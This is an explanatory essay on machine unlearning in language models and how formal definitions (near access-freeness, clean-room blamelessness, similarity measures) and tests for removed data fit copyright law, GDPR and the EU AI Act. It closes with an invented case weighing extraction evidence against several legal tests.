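The game is appealing because it doesn't depend on any particular metric. If nobody can tell the two models apart, no test can find a trace of the forget set in one that is missing from the other. Brimhall and colleagues tried the game on four unlearning methods, using a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories. The examiner guessed right more than 60% of the time at every forget set size tested, and every time when the forget set was a whole category. One of the methods has a mathematical certificate that its model is close to a retrained one. In a separate experiment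 with 1,000 forgotten pictures, the examiner identified that method's model every time, because its answers were closer to the old model's than the control's were. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because a model can be within the permitted distance of a retrained one and still be on the side nearer to the old model.

They also prove two impossibility results. One is that no unlearning method can pass if it involves no randomness. Each training run of a neural network gives a different model, so the examiner can run such a method on the old model and see which of the two models matches the result exactly. Several well-known methods fail for this reason alone.

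The other result concerns a shortcut in which a developer adds random noise to a model's answers until no training example has a visible effect, then "unlearns" by leaving the model unchanged. Since the examiner may choose the entire training set as the forget set, the shortcut works only if the noisy model is no more useful than an untrained one. Brimhall and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out adding noise during training.

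As a legal test, the game is too strict. An exact match shows that the developer ran a certain method, but not that anything of the novel survived. Copyright law doesn't prohibit signs of deletion in a model. Such signs matter more in a privacy case because they can reveal who asked for erasure, but they still don't prove that that person's address is in the weights. Passing would be excellent evidence for a developer, but failing would prove little without further tests. Brimhall and colleagues suggest weaker versions, including one where the examiner doesn't have the old model, which would be realistic for a company that never released its weights.

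### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, set aside the weights and compare only outputs. For each copyrighted work *C*, they assume a "safe" model that had no access to *C*, such as one retrained without it. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free (*k*-NAF) if, for every such work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* × safe_*C*(*y* | *x*).

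The same limit then applies to the chance of writing anything substantially similar to *C*. If the safe model would do so once in 10¹⁵ attempts and *k* is 20, the real model will do so at most about once in 10⁹ attempts.

They also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data so that each work is in only one half, trains a model on each half, and combines them:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = min{*q*₁(*y* | *x*), *q*₂(*y* | *x*)} ÷ *Z*(*x*),

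where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If only one of the models has memorized a passage, the other normally keeps its probability low.

This definition fits copyright law better than the guessing game does. Like the law, it allows for coincidence, and it limits only increases in the probability of an output. Vyas and colleagues accept that a model's weights might encode its whole training set without infringing, as long as no output resembles a protected work. In GEMA's cases, the Munich court held that encoding a work in the weights can itself infringe, so a developer in Germany could satisfy this definition and still lose a copyright case.

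*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-freeness can permit verbatim copying. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so a model can leak a little information in every answer, staying well within the limit each time, and a user can piece together the whole training set. The combined model above has another weakness, because its *k* varies with the prompt. Suppose one half-model, given a description of a novel's ideas, outputs the novel itself with certainty. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every other answer. After rescaling, the combined model also outputs the novel with certainty, even if the other half-model gave it a tiny probability.

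That half-model is artificial, but Cohen also discusses experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators. The chance of an infringing picture rose from 0.40% on one attempt to 13.64% after repeated attempts when the prompt was an image's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompts were optimized. The experiments used a somewhat different version of the algorithm from the one Vyas and colleagues proposed, so the results are stronger evidence against the general approach than against the theorem.

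Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, raise the legal objection that someone who copied a work can't defend himself by arguing that he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and concludes that the definition helps only insofar as it makes similar outputs rare.

### Blameless users in a clean room

Cohen's own definition builds on clean-room design, in which programmers write a product without seeing the original, as Altai's did when they replaced the stolen code. The equivalent here is a model trained on everything except the novel and whatever stems from it, such as translations and reviews that quote it at length. A user is β-blameless if, when working with such a model, she has a probability of at most β of producing something substantially similar to a protected work the model had no access to. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless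 user of the *real* model has a probability of at most κ of copying. Both probabilities cover everything the user does with the model, however many prompts she tries, which closes the gap in near access-freeness.

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden," meaning that at most one item in it stems from any copyrighted work. With *N* copyrighted works behind the dataset,

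κ = (e^ε × *N* + 1) × β + *N* × δ.

With 200,000 works, ε = 5 and a negligible δ, a user whose β is one in a billion has a risk of at most about 3%. If her β is one in a million, the formula gives a number above 1, which places no limit on her risk. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between these values, and describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

The same reasoning gives a tighter limit for unlearning a single novel. If a method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner and the forget set includes everything that stems from the novel, the limit on copying that novel is e^ε × β + δ, without the factor *N*. A proof of unlearning would then also prove a limit on copyright risk, at least for users who don't have the old model.

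The clean-room definition's main strength is that it separates the developer's fault from the user's. Cohen suggests a rule under which the developer pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts can check. The definition's main weakness is β, which nobody can check, including the user. Cohen admits having only a strong belief, not a good argument, that people can avoid being influenced by works they know. A golden dataset is also infeasible for training a large model from scratch, though it may be feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. The definition also protects users who copy unwittingly, whereas US copyright law generally holds people liable for copying regardless of fault.

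### How much did the original help?

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, try to measure substantial similarity itself. The plaintiff writes the shortest computer program she can that produces the disputed text with the help of her novel. The defendant writes the shortest program he can that produces it without the protected parts of the novel. Both may use facts, ideas and other free material at no cost. The cost of a program is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, and

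similarity = cost of the defendant's program − cost of the plaintiff's program.

The difference is close to zero for the alphabetical list of fifty states, since the novel doesn't help anyone produce it. It should be large for a close paraphrase of thirty scenes, because the plaintiff's program can take the events and their order from the novel and has to supply only the new wording, while the defendant's program has to supply the events and order too. Word overlap gets both cases wrong, because it is high for the list and low for the paraphrase.

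The measure has the same structure as the *Altai* test and suits an adversarial trial, because each side has reason to find the shortest program it can. Scheffler and colleagues show that it agrees with several well-known decisions. This is only moderate support, because they knew the outcomes when they decided what to count as free material in each case.

The main problem with this choice is that the measure works only after the court has separated protected expression from ideas, which is often the hardest part of the case. Scheffler and colleagues also leave the cutoff to judges. Nobody can compute the ideal value, so a court can only compare the programs that the parties submit, and for long works a small difference between two huge numbers is unreliable. Scheffler and colleagues rejected measures based on probability because a court has only the actual works, not all the works that someone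 might have written. That reason is weaker for a language model, since anyone with the weights can calculate how likely the model was to write something else.

### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

Several of these definitions treat a model as safe if it behaves much as it would have without the work. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that this is the wrong test for copyright, too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

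Requiring developers to remove all of a work's influence is too strict because copyright law is meant to let people learn from protected works. In *Nash v. CBS*, a court let a television network draw heavily on a writer's theory about the gangster John Dillinger, because anyone may use theories about historical facts. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court accepted that a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use even though it copied protected parts of the song. In both cases the original heavily influenced the later work. A developer that removed all influence of a novel would also remove ideas and facts that the novelist has no right to control.

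The test is too lenient because a model can learn a work's protected expression from other works that contain it. For example, Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe the copyright in the photograph even if the photograph were removed from the training set.

Redefining the "safe" model doesn't easily solve this. Suppose the safe model for the novel may be trained on it and generate parodies of it. The safe model for some other book wasn't trained on the novel, so it would hardly ever generate such a parody. A near access-free model has to stay close to both safe models, so it can't generate the parody either.

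Cohen replies that nobody proposed to replace copyright law with a formula, and that a developer can accept a condition that is too strict but not one that is too lenient. The golden dataset requirement is meant to handle expression that spreads from one work to others. Cohen's reply works for a developer that wants to show it is safe, but it doesn't help a novelist prove infringement, because a model that fails the condition may have taken only ideas. The mathematics fits personal data better, since a leaked diagnosis harms the patient however the model words it.

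Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use such tools to measure a work's originality by checking how common its elements are in the rest of the training data. That could help courts with the filtering that Scheffler and colleagues leave to them.

### Proportionate safeguards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires no proof of this kind. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of such models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they can sign the voluntary code to help show that they have one. Measure 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025), from a working group led by Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also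 forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation. Under Measure 1.5, rights holders can complain to a signatory that breaks these commitments, and the signatory must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

An earlier draft came closer to a standard for the weights. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* quotes the draft's promise to make "reasonable efforts" against memorization that leads a model to produce infringing outputs repeatedly. The final text dropped that promise. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, the working group's chair had said the drafters were reconsidering the measure because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition.

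The case for this approach is that companies can follow it now with existing methods, and that it requires less of a startup than of a large company. It also allows unlearning without requiring it. Measure 1.4 applies even when a company supplies its model to others, who may not install its filters. For such a model, a safeguard inside the weights would be more convincing than one outside them.

But the code specifies no leak rate, test or number of attempts, so two experts could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the safeguards were appropriate. It also states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so a signatory with an excellent filter could satisfy Measure 1.4 and still face an order like GEMA's over the lyrics in its weights. *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from NEMO, a network of museum organizations,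 gives August 2, 2026, as the planned start of full enforcement, including fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027.

### Unlearning as a way to comply with the AI Act

Marino and colleagues go through the AI Act and find six purposes that unlearning might serve. They don't count filters as unlearning. Each purpose needs its own measure of success:

| Purpose | What to measure | Main difficulty |
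|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the system makes fewer errors | Finding the bad data |
| Bias | Differences in results between groups | Unlearning can't supply missing data |
| Attacks that extract confidential data | Whether the attacks still succeed | New attacks, and new risks for other people's data |
| Poisoned training data | Whether the planted behavior is gone | Current methods mostly fail |
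| Other harmful outputs | How often the harmful behavior occurs | Harmful knowledge is not confined to particular documents |
| Copyright | How likely the model is to produce similar works | Similar outputs can come from other data |

An approximate method could be good enough for the first of these purposes, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and leave only those that are "acceptable." Nobody needs to prove that the data has left the weights. If a hospital's system makes fewer errors after its developer unlearns mislabeled scans, it doesn't matter whether someone could still work out which scans they were.

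Copyright is different because a developer can break the law by training on a work in the first place. Marino and colleagues therefore assume that unlearning can't cure a violation of an opt-out from text and data mining, though they would like lawmakers to confirm this. Unlearning could still prevent some further infringement through outputs. Marino and colleagues want lawmakers to endorse unlearning explicitly as a means of compliance, but they say the methods are not yet ready for several of these purposes.

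### An invented case

The following case is invented. A developer runs a chatbot and has also published the model's weights. It unlearns a novel, using as its reference an earlier version of the model from before the novel came out. The novel ends with a passage of 50 tokens, about 37 words, that names the author's real neighbor and describes his illness. An examiner reports four facts:

1. The model passes the forget-quality test, with a p-value of 0.16 on 40 questions about the novel.
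2. If the prompt is the text just before the final passage, the chance that one sample reproduces the passage has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001. That still gives about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 samples, and near certainty in 10,000.
3. The model retells the plot closely, scene by scene.
4. After brief fine-tuning on the novel's *other* chapters, the chance is back at 0.5.

Suppose the earlier version, which wasn't trained on the book, gives the passage a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. A compression program would need 1 bit to encode the passage with the old model, 10 with the unlearned one, and 166 with the earlier version. Unlearning made the passage 500 times less likely, but this added only 9 of the 165 bits that separate the old model from the earlier version. The unlearned model can't be *k*-near access-free for any *k* below about 156. If it is typical of what the method produces, the method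 can't be an (ε, δ)-unlearner unless δ is about 0.001 or ε is above 100. The model still passed the forget-quality test because the test had few questions and none required the model to produce the passage.

The legal tests treat these facts very differently.

| Legal test | Passed forget-quality test | Passage at 0.001 per sample | Close retelling of plot | Passage back after fine-tuning | Further evidence needed |
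|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: infringing outputs | Little weight, since the court compares texts | Each output can count, but 37 words may be too few unless they are central | Strongest claim; a jury could find substantial similarity | Little bearing on what the unmodified model writes | Actual outputs, their likely source, facts about fair use |
| EU: infringing outputs | Little weight | Can infringe if the words express creative choices | Infringes if creative elements are recognizable | Little bearing | Comparison element by element; possible exceptions |
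| US: model as a copy (no ruling yet) | Weak evidence that the passage is gone | Depends on whether 1,000 attempts count as straightforward | Helps if the weights hold the protected plot | Strong evidence if any means of reconstruction counts | Other sampling settings; same fine-tuning on the earlier version |
| Munich court: reproduction in the model (OpenAI ruling under appeal) | Would not outweigh a matching output | One match may be enough | Open, since GEMA's cases concerned lyrics and melodies | Supports the claim that the model still stores the passage | Full record of attempts; proof that the prompt didn't supply the words |
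| England: importing an infringing copy (*Getty*, under appeal) | Weak evidence that the passage is gone | Evidence about a specific work, which Getty did not rely on | Uncertain | Supports the claim that the model contains the passage | Where the import took place; what the developer knew |
| Order not to output the novel | Shows some effort | Any output of the passage breaks the order | Breaks it only if the order covers paraphrases | Matters only if the order covers the weights | Wording of the order; the developer's precautions |
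| Order to delete models developed with the novel | None | None | None | None | Training records |
| GDPR: the neighbor's data | Doesn't test for his data | Extraction is probably too likely to ignore | Matters if it reveals facts about him | Shows that people with the weights can recover his data | Who has access, and by what means; exceptions such as free expression |
| EU code, Measure 1.4 | Part of the developer's record | No fixed limit | Counts if it is an infringing reproduction | Suggests a fragile safeguard | Which other safeguards were feasible for this company |

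At the rate measured in the 10,000 samples, a reader who tries the prompt five times has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the passage. If 10,000 readers try it once each, about ten will see it. Few people would type in the text just before the ending, though, so the rate among ordinary users should be far lower, and the developer would stress this in a fair use defense. Under an order not to output the novel, the measured rate hurts the defense, because the developer can hardly call the next leak unforeseeable.

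Even after a full retrain, the model might still retell the plot if reviews and fan sites in the retain set describe the story scene by scene. That would be a success under every definition based on retraining, but the novelist could still sue over the retelling.

The fine-tuning result is good evidence about what the weights contain because the examiner left the final passage out of the training text. But the other chapters might contain hints, so the examiner should also fine-tune the earlier version on them. If the passage stays extremely improbable in that version, what came back was already in the unlearned model. The result is weaker evidence of harm to the novelist's sales, since anyone who can fine-tune a model on the other chapters probably has the book.

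The examiner could also run a test that takes much less computation, setting the model to choose the most likely token every time. A probability of 0.001 for a 50-token passage corresponds to about 0.87 per token, and if all the tokens are near that value, the passage will appear on the first attempt. If it doesn't appear, unlearning may have made one or two words very unlikely and left the rest unchanged. The examiner can then type in those words and see whether the model finishes the passage.
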